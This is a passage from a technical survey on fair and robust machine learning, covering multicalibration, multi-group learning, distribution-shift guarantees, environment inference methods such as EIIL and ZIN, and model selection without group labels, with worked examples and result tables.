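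Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration within every group S in a chosen class. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance ε if, for every S and every predicted value v,

| v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v | ≤ ε

The definition allows exceptions for up to a share ε of each group. To find such a predictor, their algorithm

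1. assigns everybody a probability of 50%;
2. sorts the predictions into narrow bins and, for every group and bin, compares the average prediction with the actual frequency of the outcome, skipping sets of people too small to measure;
3. when the two differ by too much, shifts the predictions for everybody in that group and bin by the difference;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing to correct, then replaces the predictions in each bin with their average.

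Suppose a hospital's model assigns a 30% risk of complications to 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have complications. The model looks calibrated. But 100 of the 200 women over 70 among these patients have complications, so the algorithm raises the women's predictions from 30% to 50%. The other 800 patients still have a prediction of 30%, although only 200 of them, or 25%, have complications. If the class includes the whole population and the tolerance is below five points, the algorithm later lowers their predictions to 25%. Raising the women's predictions may also upset the calibration of other patients who already had a prediction of 50%, so one pass through the groups is seldom enough.

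The process must still end, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Let δ be the difference between the true average and the average prediction in the set being corrected. Adding δ to a prediction x reduces its squared distance from the true probability p by

(p − x)² − (p − x − δ)² = 2δ(p − x) − δ²

The average of p − x over the set is δ, so the average reduction is 2δ² − δ² = δ². In the hospital example, the first correction reduces the average squared distance over the 1,000 patients by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. If every corrected set contains at least 1% of the population and is off by at least 0.1, each correction reduces the population's average squared distance by at least 0.0001. If everybody starts at 50%, that average is at most 0.25 before any corrections, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

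For the same reason, multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is at most 6ε higher than that of the best model in any chosen set. A developer can therefore correct an existing model instead of starting from 50%. The hard part is again the search in step 2, which takes time proportional to the number of groups if the algorithm checks them one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that finding a multicalibrated predictor is, in the worst case, as hard as weak agnostic learning.

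The algorithm can overfit its sample because the sets it checks depend on earlier corrections. The original version adds noise to its answers to limit overfitting. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how much data the task requires when the error, ε, is the sum of miscalibration over all predicted values. The number of examples must grow like 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. By the same measure, the original algorithm's guarantee requires a sample that grows like 1/ε⁷, so halving the guaranteed error takes 128 times as much data.

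A multicalibrated model can still have high worst-subgroup error, because its probabilities can match the outcome rates in every group while being uninformative about individuals. If exactly half of every group in the class has the outcome, a model that assigns 50% to everybody is perfectly multicalibrated, even if some other rule could predict every outcome.

### One predictor that competes with the best model for each group

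Multi-group learning addresses accuracy directly. Rothblum and Yona start from a class of groups G and a reference class H of ordinary models. They ask for a single predictor f such that, for every group g in G with at least a share α of the population,

R_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of R_g(h) + ε

In terms of the regret discussed earlier, f must have a regret of at most ε on every group. This also limits the worst-subgroup risk:

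max over g of R_g(f) ≤ max over g of [ min over h of R_g(h) ] + ε ≤ min over h of [ max over g of R_g(h) ] + ε

The last step holds because choosing a separate model for each group cannot give a higher worst risk than using one model for all. The predictor's worst-subgroup risk is therefore at most ε above the lowest that any single model in H achieves, and it can be well below that value.

It can do better because f need not belong to H. In fact, f often has to lie outside H, since the best model for one group can be terrible for another. If the groups do not overlap, f can use each group's best model. If they do overlap, f also needs a rule for which model to apply to people in more than one group.

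Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of 100 patients will be readmitted, and H contains only two models, "yes for everybody" and "no for everybody". Forty patients are older and not diabetic, and 36 of them are readmitted. Forty are diabetic and not older, and 4 of them are readmitted. Twenty are both older and diabetic, and 18 of them are readmitted. The best model for the 60 older patients is "yes", with an error of 10%, and the best for the 60 diabetic patients is "no", with an error of 37%, so no single model in H achieves the lowest error for both groups.

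*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) proposes an algorithm called Prepend. It starts with the best model for the whole population, then looks for a group on which some model in H does clearly better than the current predictor. It puts that group and model at the top of a list of rules and repeats the search. To make a prediction, it uses the model from the first rule whose group includes the person.

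| Current list | Error, older | Error, diabetic | Error, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody: yes | 10% | 63% | 42% |
| Diabetic: no. Everybody else: yes | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Older: yes. Other diabetic: no. Everybody else: yes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first new rule reduces error for diabetic patients but increases it for older patients, and the second reverses that increase. The final list is much more accurate for diabetic patients than any model in H because it treats older diabetic patients differently from younger ones. Each new rule lowers the overall error by the group's share of patients times the improvement on that group, here 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.16, so the list cannot grow forever.

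Unlike a model trained by group DRO, this predictor requires data on whether a person is older or diabetic every time it makes a prediction. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race therefore could not use a list with rules about race.

Multi-group learning also requires a suitable loss. If a group's loss is the average of its members' losses, a predictor that suits every group always exists. Rothblum and Yona show that one may not exist for some other losses, because two overlapping groups can require opposite predictions for the people they share. One such loss combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently.

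### How much data and computation multi-group learning takes

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and models, which makes very large classes feasible. The table omits these logarithms and all constants, so its last column is useful only for comparing the methods. Tosh and Hsu calculated the entry for Rothblum and Yona.

| Method | Examples needed grow like | Value at ε = α = 0.1 |
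|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | 1/(ε⁸α) | 1,000,000,000 |
| Prepend | 1/(ε³α²) | 100,000 |
| Sleeping experts | 1/(ε²α) | 1,000 |

The real data requirements are much higher. The constant in the guarantee for Prepend alone is over 42,000, so a developer can use these results to see how the need for data grows, but not to decide how much to collect.

Tosh and Hsu adapted the "sleeping experts" method from online learning. Each expert is a pair of a group and a model, and is awake only when the current example belongs to its group. The algorithm goes through the data once and shifts weight towards experts that predict well while awake. For each prediction, it then picks one stage of this process at random, along with one of the experts awake at that stage. The method needs about as much data as training a model for a single group known in advance. However, it has to store a weight for every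 pair, so a million groups and a million models would require a trillion weights.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, gives an algorithm that does not need to store these weights. It repeatedly calls a search routine that returns the best pair of a group and a model for a weighted set of examples. When error is measured as each group's excess risk multiplied by its share, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε². Okoroafor proves that no method can do substantially better, even with unlimited computation. To guarantee an excess risk of at most ε within every group above the floor, the algorithm needs a number of examples that grows like 1/(ε²α²).

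Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, the search routine's task of finding the best pair of group and model can be intractable even when finding each one alone is easy. But if each person belongs to at most k groups and the algorithm can list them, ordinary training on weighted examples is enough, and a tolerance of ε takes at most 2k/ε training runs. If the groups are all those defined by fixing the values of some of ten attributes, each person belongs to 1,024 of them, so a tolerance of 0.1 takes up to 20,480 runs. That many runs is realistic for small models on tabular data but not for large neural networks.

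*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the excess risk must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even when H contains only two models. By that formula, going from ten groups to a million multiplies the excess risk by only about 2.4. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) matches the best known rates with a different method that also handles infinitely many groups, provided that their VC dimension is finite. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that if each group has some model in H that is perfect on it, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples from the group instead of its square root. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10 times as much data instead of 100 times. These papers are theoretical, and their results don't show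 how well such predictors work on benchmarks like Waterbirds.

### A guarantee for new populations

A model trained at one hospital may later be used at another with a different mix of patients. Analysts usually estimate an average outcome in the new (target) population, such as its death rate, by propensity scoring. They estimate how much more or less common each kind of person is in the target population than in the original (source) population, then reweight the source data accordingly. This requires a new statistical model for every target.

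Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), show that one multicalibrated predictor can replace all these models. The analyst trains it once on the source and then averages its predictions over the people in any target. Write w(x) for how many times more common people with features x are in the target than in the source. Then

average outcome in target = E_source[ w(x) × y ]

average prediction in target = E_source[ w(x) × p(x) ]

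and the error of the estimate is the difference, E_source[ w(x) × (y − p(x)) ]. Ordinary multicalibration applies to groups, to which a person either belongs or does not. Kim and colleagues extend it to weights like w(x), so that a predictor multicalibrated for a class containing w keeps this difference below ε. Their theorem covers imperfect classes too. For every target,

error of the multicalibrated estimate ≤ error of the propensity estimate + ε + Δ

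where Δ is the average distance between the true weights and weights in the chosen class. The proof needs only a weaker property called multiaccuracy, in which the predictions are right on average for each weighting, without a separate check at every predicted value.

The first equation above holds only under covariate shift, meaning the mix of people changes while the chance of each outcome given the features stays the same. If the second hospital has a better treatment, patients with the same features have a lower death rate there, and the guarantee fails.

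Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys. They trained on 20,050 adults from one survey (the source) and estimated 15-year mortality in the other (the target). Mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, largely because the source contained more old people. They also treated 12 subgroups by sex, age and ethnicity as separate targets. The table gives the size of the errors in percentage points.

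| Method | Error, whole target | Largest error in any subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Source average, unadjusted | 10.1 | 18.6 (white) |
| Propensity scoring, one model | 2.4 | 4.2 (aged 65–69) |
| Propensity scoring, one model per subgroup | – | 5.2 (aged 65–69) |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 6.0 (aged 18–24) |
| Random forest trained on propensity-weighted data | 0.4 | 5.4 (aged 65–69) |
| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.5 | 2.2 (aged 75 and over) |

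The multicalibrated forest had the smallest worst-subgroup error, even though it used no data from the target in training. It improved on the plain forest in 11 of the 12 subgroups, all except people aged 75 and over. It overestimated the death rate among people aged 18 to 24 by only 1.8 percentage points, but this was a 79% overestimate because just 2.2% of them died.

The choice of class also matters. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues created increasingly extreme shifts between source and target. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees stayed accurate when a decision tree described the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic model described it.

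Wu, Cui and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend the approach to cases where the relation between features and outcomes also changes. They let the functions that define the groups depend on the label as well as the features. They prove that this extended multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which requires the relation between a model's predictions and the outcomes to stay the same under every condition of data collection. Their algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, corrects an existing model through a series of regressions. They report that it performs better than earlier methods on real datasets with distribution shift.

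Universal adaptability concerns averages over a population. It does not guarantee accurate predictions for individuals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

### Groups that the recorded features cannot describe

All these guarantees apply only to groups that a rule in the class can pick out. Rules based on people's records cannot separate those whose records are identical but whose risks differ, as in the earlier example of reoffending. If two equally common kinds of patient have the same records but complication rates of 10% and 50%, a model that predicts 30% for all of them is multicalibrated for every class of rules on those records and competes with any reference model based on the same records.

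The features need not include the sensitive attribute. If postcode and occupation together identify most members of a minority, a rule that uses both will cover much of it. But recording membership may not be enough. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a bank that knows only whether each applicant belongs to a disadvantaged community. Multicalibration cannot protect the community's creditworthy members in this case, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from its other members.

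Rothblum and Yona add that a developer who wants to discriminate could exploit this by deleting the features that describe a group, or by choosing a reference class in which every model serves the group badly. They recommend scrutinising the choices of groups and reference class separately. An auditor can also collect attributes that the model never uses. In the framework of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor needs only each person's protected attributes, the right answer and the model's decision. A modest sample with richer records can therefore expose a group that the training data could not describe, provided someone thinks to record the relevant attribute.

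## Carrying fairness methods over to data from a new distribution

A model may have to work on data from a new distribution, as when a hospital buys a model trained on another hospital's patients or a lender's applicants change during a recession. Universal adaptability, described above, covers averages over a new population. The definition of a size floor directly implies one guarantee for the errors of individual predictions.

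### The new distributions that a size floor covers

No kind of person can be more than 1/α times as common in a group with a share of α as in the whole population, and the converse also holds. Let P be the training distribution and Q any test distribution in which nothing is more than 1/α times as common as in P. Then α × Q never exceeds P, so whatever remains of P after subtracting it can be rescaled into a distribution Q′:

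P = α × Q + (1 − α) × Q′

This is the equation by which Li and colleagues define a subpopulation of share α. Q therefore has the distribution of a possible group, even if the test data come from another city or another decade, and the CVaR bound applies to it:

if q(x, y) ≤ p(x, y)/α everywhere, then the average loss on Q ≤ CVaR_α(h)

In the opening example, with losses of 0.9 and 0.1, CVaR at a floor of 0.2 is 0.5. If the badly served tenth of the population becomes five times as common, it makes up half of all users and the average loss is exactly 0.5. If it becomes eight times as common, the average loss is 0.74 and the guarantee no longer applies.

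When groups can be defined only by features, as in the marginal DRO of Duchi and colleagues, the guarantee covers only covariate shift within the same limit, not changes in how well a feature predicts the label.

Coloured MNIST shows that the broader guarantee can be of little use. Colour disagrees with the label for 15% of training images and 90% of test images, so the mismatched images become six times as common. A floor of one sixth, or about 17%, covers this change. However, the earlier formula for the critical size shows that the best model for any floor up to 30% gives both labels equal probability, so the guarantee holds only because the model no longer predicts anything. A model that used shape alone would be right 75% of the time on the same test data, but DRO rejects it because images with flipped labels also count as a group. The objective includes no information that the relationship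 between colour and label will change while the one between shape and label will not.

### Shifts beyond the limit

The guarantee gives no protection on new kinds of input. As Zhai and colleagues note, DRO considers only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, so anything with zero probability in training also has zero probability in the worst case. If a hospital installs a scanner that produces images unlike any in the training set, the ratio of those images' new frequency to their training frequency is infinite, and no floor above zero covers them.

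A model that does well on its worst subpopulation might still do better on such data. Li and colleagues examined this with satellite images to be sorted into 62 types of building and land use. They estimated the worst-case loss of four trained models on images from before 2014, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018. One model was based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and another was a standard network trained by ERM. Both had an accuracy of 61% and an average loss of 2.78 on the older images. On the newer images, the CLIP model's loss was 2.84 and the standard network's was 3.50. For the newer images from Africa, the losses were 3.08 and 5.41.

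The researchers report that they could identify the better model from their worst-case estimate, using only the older images. This is useful evidence about ranking models, but it comes from four models and one dataset. The better model, CLIP, still performed poorly in Africa, with 38% accuracy compared with 33% for the standard network.

### How fairness criteria correspond to distribution-shift methods

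Researchers on fairness and on distribution shift have often arrived at the same mathematical aims. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, pair up methods from the two fields by the quantity that each one equalises or minimises. Fairness researchers calculate it for demographic groups and distribution-shift researchers for environments. The main pairs are:

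| Aim | Groups labelled? | Distribution-shift method | Fairness method or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every group | Yes | Risk extrapolation (REx) | CVaR fairness |
| Lowest worst-group loss | Yes | Group DRO | – |
| Lowest loss under the worst reweighting of the data | No | DRO | Chi-square DRO for unknown groups, adversarial reweighting |
| Equal outcome rates among examples that the model represents alike | Yes | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Group sufficiency |
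| The same | No | EIIL | EIIL |
| Equal average predictions among examples with the same true label | Yes | C-DANN, PGI | Equalised odds |

The empty cell could hold the minimax fairness of Martinez and colleagues, which has the same objective as group DRO. Group sufficiency requires a score to mean the same thing for everybody. If 30% of the men with a certain score repay their loans, 30% of the women with that score should repay too. IRM imposes this condition on environments. Write Φ(x) for the model's internal representation of an input. For every value v and every pair of environments,

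E[ y | Φ(x) = v, environment 1 ] = E[ y | Φ(x) = v, environment 2 ]

In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label more often in one training environment than in the other, so a representation based on colour violates the condition. Shape matches the label equally often in both, so a representation based on shape satisfies it.

A fairness method will not necessarily work on data from a new distribution. Fairness methods aim to satisfy a condition for groups already in the data, while methods for distribution shift aim to satisfy it in unsampled environments too. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) gives conditions under which one method achieves both. The method keeps only representations whose average squared size and relation to the outcome are the same in all labelled training environments, then picks the most accurate predictor that uses one of them. If the training environments differ enough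 to expose every representation that would change in some other environment, this predictor has the lowest achievable worst-case error across all environments, seen or unseen. It is then also multicalibrated in each environment, provided that the permitted predictors include the true average outcomes. Both results require environment labels.

### Inferring environments from a biased model

EIIL, the method that Creager and colleagues propose, creates the environments itself. It uses the IRM objective, which adds a penalty to the ordinary risk R_e in each environment e:

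sum over e of { R_e(h) + λ × | rate of change of R_e as the outputs of h are scaled up or down | }

If one model is the best possible in every environment, rescaling its outputs cannot lower the loss in any of them, so the penalty is zero. Now take a model that uses only colour and makes predictions with 85% confidence. Its loss would fall if it were more confident in the environment where colour predicts the correct label 90% of the time, and less confident in the one where colour does so 80% of the time. Its penalty is therefore positive in both.

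EIIL first looks for the environments that make this penalty as large as possible, and then trains a model to avoid it:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the reference model's penalty.
3. Assign each example to an environment at random according to its probability.
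4. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, the most damaging split puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for 100% of images in the first environment and 0% in the second, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. Shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both, so the second model can satisfy the condition by relying on shape.

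| Dataset and score | ERM | EIIL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM with the original environments) |
| Adult with reversed correlations, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | 61.3% (adversarial reweighting) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO with labels) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO with labels) |

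On Coloured MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environments and came within seven points of the 75% ceiling that the flipped labels impose.

Creager and colleagues built the Adult test by resampling the census records. In the training data, 94% of men and 6% of women have a high income, and in the test data the figures are reversed. A model that predicted income from sex alone would score 94% in training and 6% in the test. People who don't fit the training pattern become about 16 times as common, so the CVaR guarantee would need a floor of about 6%. Adversarial reweighting, which trains a second network to choose the weights, doubled ERM's accuracy, and EIIL scored 17 points higher still. However, the researchers used the test data to pick the best of 20 settings for each method, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do. They consider the scores too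 optimistic but the ranking still informative.

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. EIIL assigned most images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water to the same inferred environment, although it had no background labels. The reference model worked best after a single pass through the training data, probably because a network first learns easy features such as the background. Inferring the environments took little time, and the whole procedure took 0.4% longer than group DRO.

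The CivilComments result is much weaker evidence for the method. With 269,038 training comments, the researchers used a shortcut and split the comments by whether the reference model classified them correctly, as Just Train Twice (Liu et al.) does. They then tuned the reference model on validation data with group labels, and the version they selected predicted the same label for every comment, so its mistakes were all the comments with the other label. This in effect turned EIIL into group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the groups, and the gain of about five points came from balancing the labels.

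### Why EIIL needs the first model to rely on the wrong feature

In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label for 85% of training images and shape for 75%, so ERM learns colour. Flipping fewer labels can reverse this. With only 5% flipped, shape matches the label for 95% of training images and ERM learns shape, which is the right feature.

The reference model now makes mistakes mainly on images where shape disagrees with the label, so EIIL splits the images by whether the two agree. Shape then looks completely unreliable across the two inferred environments, while colour looks stable, so the second model learns colour and fails when the colours reverse in the test data.

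Creager and colleagues confirmed this by varying the share of flipped labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a rule that used only colour, EIIL did well whatever the share of flipped labels, so the reference model had caused the problem, not the later steps.

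A developer who does not know which feature is spurious cannot tell which of these situations applies. The researchers suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data containing the expected shift, but the developer must then know what kind of shift to expect.

### Two processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the difficulty does not come from EIIL's design. They treat invariant features as the direct causes of the label and compare two processes that generate data with a binary label and two binary features, here called shape and colour. Each process draws half its data from each of two environments.

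| | Process A: shape is invariant | Process B: colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| How often shape matches the label, environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| How often colour matches the label, environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Shape and colour in the mixed data | 75%, 85% | 75%, 85% |

In process A, shape causes the label, which influences colour. In process B, colour causes the label, which influences shape. The two features are independent given the label in both processes, so under either one, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of mixed examples. Only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

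The processes thus give the same joint distribution of features and labels, so a developer can't tell them apart with any amount of mixed data. The ambiguity here is about which feature will remain reliable, whereas earlier it was about which groups the data contained. With environment labels, a developer can easily resolve it by seeing which feature's match rate changes between environments.

Process A is the usual Coloured MNIST. The researchers also built MCOLOR, a version for process B. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The researchers included Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

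| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels does well on at most one of the two datasets. No single rule based on the two features would score above about 55% on both tests, even if the developer knew that the spurious feature would match 10% of the time.

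Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to any distribution of inputs and labels that mixes several environments and has both invariant and spurious features. Some other choice of "invariant" and "spurious" features always generates the same distribution with suitable noise, and its invariant set includes something that was originally spurious. Inputs and labels alone therefore never determine which features are invariant. Methods such as EIIL can still succeed, but only when an assumption built into them holds. EIIL assumes that ERM relies mainly on the spurious feature, which is true of Coloured MNIST but false of MCOLOR.

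Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for graphs, such as the structures of molecules. They propose to avoid it by assuming "variation consistency", which means that the invariant part is either more informative about the label than the spurious part in every environment, or less informative in every environment. They say that this resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but both processes appear to satisfy the assumption. Shape is the less informative feature in both environments of process A, and colour is the more informative one in both environments of process B. A developer would also have to know whether the invariant feature is the more or the less informative one. Chen and colleagues' method supplies this knowledge through an assistant model that must be sensitive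 to changes of environment.

### Using time, place or other records to find environments

Environment labels settle the matter in the example, but many datasets lack them. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses auxiliary information Z that often comes with the data, such as the date or location of a photograph. A small network ρ uses Z to assign each example to one of K environments, possibly with some probability for each. The model minimises the following objective, while ρ tries to maximise it:

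average loss + λ × the sum over k of { loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k alone }

The second part penalises the model for using a feature whose meaning changes between environments, since separate classifiers would then do better. It is zero if the features mean the same thing in every environment, because separate classifiers then have no advantage.

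The crucial difference from EIIL is that ρ depends only on Z. EIIL can assign each example to any environment, so it can group together all the examples on which the invariant feature is wrong and make that feature look unstable. Splitting the images by date cannot do this if labelling errors are equally common every year.

Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions on Z are both necessary and sufficient for ZIN to identify the invariant features, under some further assumptions about the model and data:

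- Once the invariant features are known, Z must add no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data by Z must change how well that feature predicts the label.

The first condition excludes the label itself and anything that directly causes it or results from it. It also fails if annotators become more careful over the years, because shape would then predict the label better in recent images and look unstable. The second condition fails if Z is unrelated to the spurious feature. For example, the date would be useless if colours matched the labels equally often every year. Checking either condition requires some knowledge of how the data was produced.

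| Task and score | Auxiliary information | ERM | EIIL | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated change over time, worst test accuracy | Time | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| Smiling in CelebA, worst test accuracy | Seven facial annotations | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | Latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| House prices, worst mean squared error | Year of construction | 0.670 | 1.391 | 0.482 |

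EIIL did worst in the setting in the first row. In the other five simulated settings, its worst accuracy was above ERM's but below ZIN's. In all six, ZIN came within a point of IRM with the true environments.

In the CelebA task, smiling was correlated with gender, and ZIN did not have the gender labels. ZIN did no better than ERM with one annotation, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations is "high cheekbones", which people may notice more when somebody is smiling. If so, the smiling label influences Z and the first condition fails, yet ZIN still improved.

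For land cover, the researchers trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on Africa. When they replaced location with climate variables, ZIN's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.5%, below EIIL's. They attribute this to the first condition, since climate helps determine what grows in a place. For house prices, they trained the models on houses built up to 1950 and tested them on newer ones. IRM with a manual division into decades had a worst error of 0.682, slightly higher than ERM's, so a developer with useful auxiliary information can still divide the data badly.

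### When environment labels are not enough

Labelled environments help only if they differ in ways that separate invariant features from those that merely look invariant. In simulated two-feature examples from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two different sets of features both look invariant across two environments, and adding a third environment rules out one of them.

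Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference between environments by a parameter γ, roughly how far the average of a spurious feature moves between them. If γ is zero, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If the environments differ in every spurious direction, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ² in the setting they analyse, so environments that differ half as much require about four times as much data. Data from a few very different environments, such as hospitals, can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

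An invariant method can also fail because finding the invariant feature takes too much computation, even when the data are sufficient to identify it. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can. The proof assumes that a related problem, finding a hidden pattern that involves only a few variables, is computationally hard. The constructed problems are deliberately difficult, and the result does not imply that ordinary datasets are like them.

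### Treating similar people alike under covariate shift

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and it does not require a list of groups. Formally, two people's predictions can differ by at most a constant times the distance between them, measured by a "fair metric" that somebody has to choose. The leading example in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) is predicting people's occupations from their biographies. A model might change its prediction from "attorney" to "paralegal" when the name and pronouns change from male to female. The fair metric treats two biographies that differ only in this way as close together, so changing the prediction would violate the fairness requirement.

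The same requirement can help when the population changes. Suppose most attorneys in the training data are men, while the new population contains many more women. If the model must treat the two versions of a biography alike, what it learned about male attorneys carries over to female ones. One way to enforce this is to add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

(λ/n²) × the sum over i and j of K(x_i, x_j) × (f(x_i) − f(x_j))²

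K is large for similar pairs, so the penalty is high when similar people get different predictions. The sum includes unlabelled examples from the new population. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift,

error on the new data ≤ C₁ × (error on the training data + λ × unevenness of the model) + C₂ × unevenness of the true relation

"Unevenness" means the penalty without the factor λ, and error is relative to the true average outcome for each input. The last term is small only if similar people have similar outcomes. This is plausible for attorneys, whose biographies describe the same work whatever the pronoun. But if the right dose of a drug depends on sex, a metric that ignores sex makes the last term large, and enforcing fairness would make predictions worse.

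Another of their theorems requires no data from the new population. It covers every distribution that results from moving the training inputs by at most a chosen distance on average. The squared error on any of these distributions is at most four times the sum of the squared error on the training distribution and two unevenness terms, one for the model and one for the true relation. Unlike the density-ratio guarantee, this one applies to inputs that never occurred in training, as long as they are close to inputs that did.

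The researchers compared four fairness methods with ordinary training on the biographies. They took the accuracy for the lower-scoring gender in each occupation, then averaged over occupations. Ordinary training scored 77.9%. SenSeI, which the second theorem covers, and the related method SenSR both scored 80.2%, and CLP scored 79.9%. GLIF, which uses the penalty above and is the method closest to the first theorem, scored 77.6%, no better than ordinary training.

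The gains of about two points suggest that fairness methods can make a model less sensitive to the mix of men and women. They do not extend to groups that nobody suspects, because the researchers built the fair metric knowing that names and pronouns should not matter. Methods for adapting to a new domain can also improve fairness. Mukherjee and colleagues used them to make the model's features for male and female biographies look alike, which made its predictions more consistent when names and pronouns changed. SenSeI, which was designed for fairness, produced more consistent predictions than these methods did.

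### A claim that fairness and robustness problems are equivalent

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, November 2025) makes a stronger claim. It measures bias by the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y), which is how much a model's prediction Ŷ reveals about an attribute A once the true label Y is known. The attribute can be a protected characteristic, a spurious feature or an environment. The main theorem states that a model's worst-group accuracy will be similar on two datasets if its bias is similar on both and their inputs overlap enough. A developer could then use a method's results on a problem with a spurious background to predict how it would do on a fairness problem.

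The theorem cannot be right as stated. Suppose a model's predictions are unrelated to the attribute on both datasets, so its bias is zero on each. The theorem then implies equal worst-group accuracy. But half of the second dataset could consist of blurred images that the model always gets wrong, whatever the attribute. The model could then be right every time on the first dataset and half the time on the second, although half of the inputs overlap. The mistake seems to be in the proof's first step, which uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the error rate when it actually gives a lower bound.

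Mehta also derives a rule for converting a spurious correlation of strength α into an equivalent imbalance between groups. When the labels are equally common, the imbalance is (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1. If 95% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones have an attribute, α is 0.9 and the ratio is 19 to 1. But positive examples with the attribute already outnumber negative ones with it by 19 to 1 in that dataset, so the rule gives a second description of the same problem and does not connect it to a different one.

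The experiments do not support the claim either. The paper reports that matched problems differ by less than three percentage points in worst-group accuracy, but three of the six pairs it counts as successes differ by 3.7, 5.1 and 5.8 points. It gives the gap between CelebA and CivilComments as 5.1 points, but in its table of results the gap is at least 10 points for all four training methods. In another experiment, methods trained on CelebA's photographs score nearly as well on Adult's census records as methods trained on those records, but the paper does not explain how an image model could process a table of ages and occupations.

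## Choosing and judging a model without group labels

A training method usually produces many candidate models, one for each combination of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the size floor) and stopping time that the developer tries. Developers normally compare the candidates on validation data held back from training. If the validation examples have group labels, the developer can pick the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy. Many methods that train without group labels still depend on having them in the validation data to make this choice.

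### Group labels at the validation stage

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Just Train Twice needs group labels for validation. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply, as did that of CVaR training and Learning from Failure. They point out that validation sets are two to ten times smaller than training sets and therefore cheaper to label. That saving only helps developers who already know which groups to label.

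Model selection still commonly depends on group information. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method in its comparison uses group information to choose the final model, including those designed to do without it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* gives this dependence as one reason for leaving such methods out of its main analysis.

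The choice of model matters because worst-group accuracy can change a lot during training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that this accuracy peaked early and then declined for several methods, including group DRO. Methods that trained without group labels were also more sensitive to hyperparameters, so poor tuning can harm them most.

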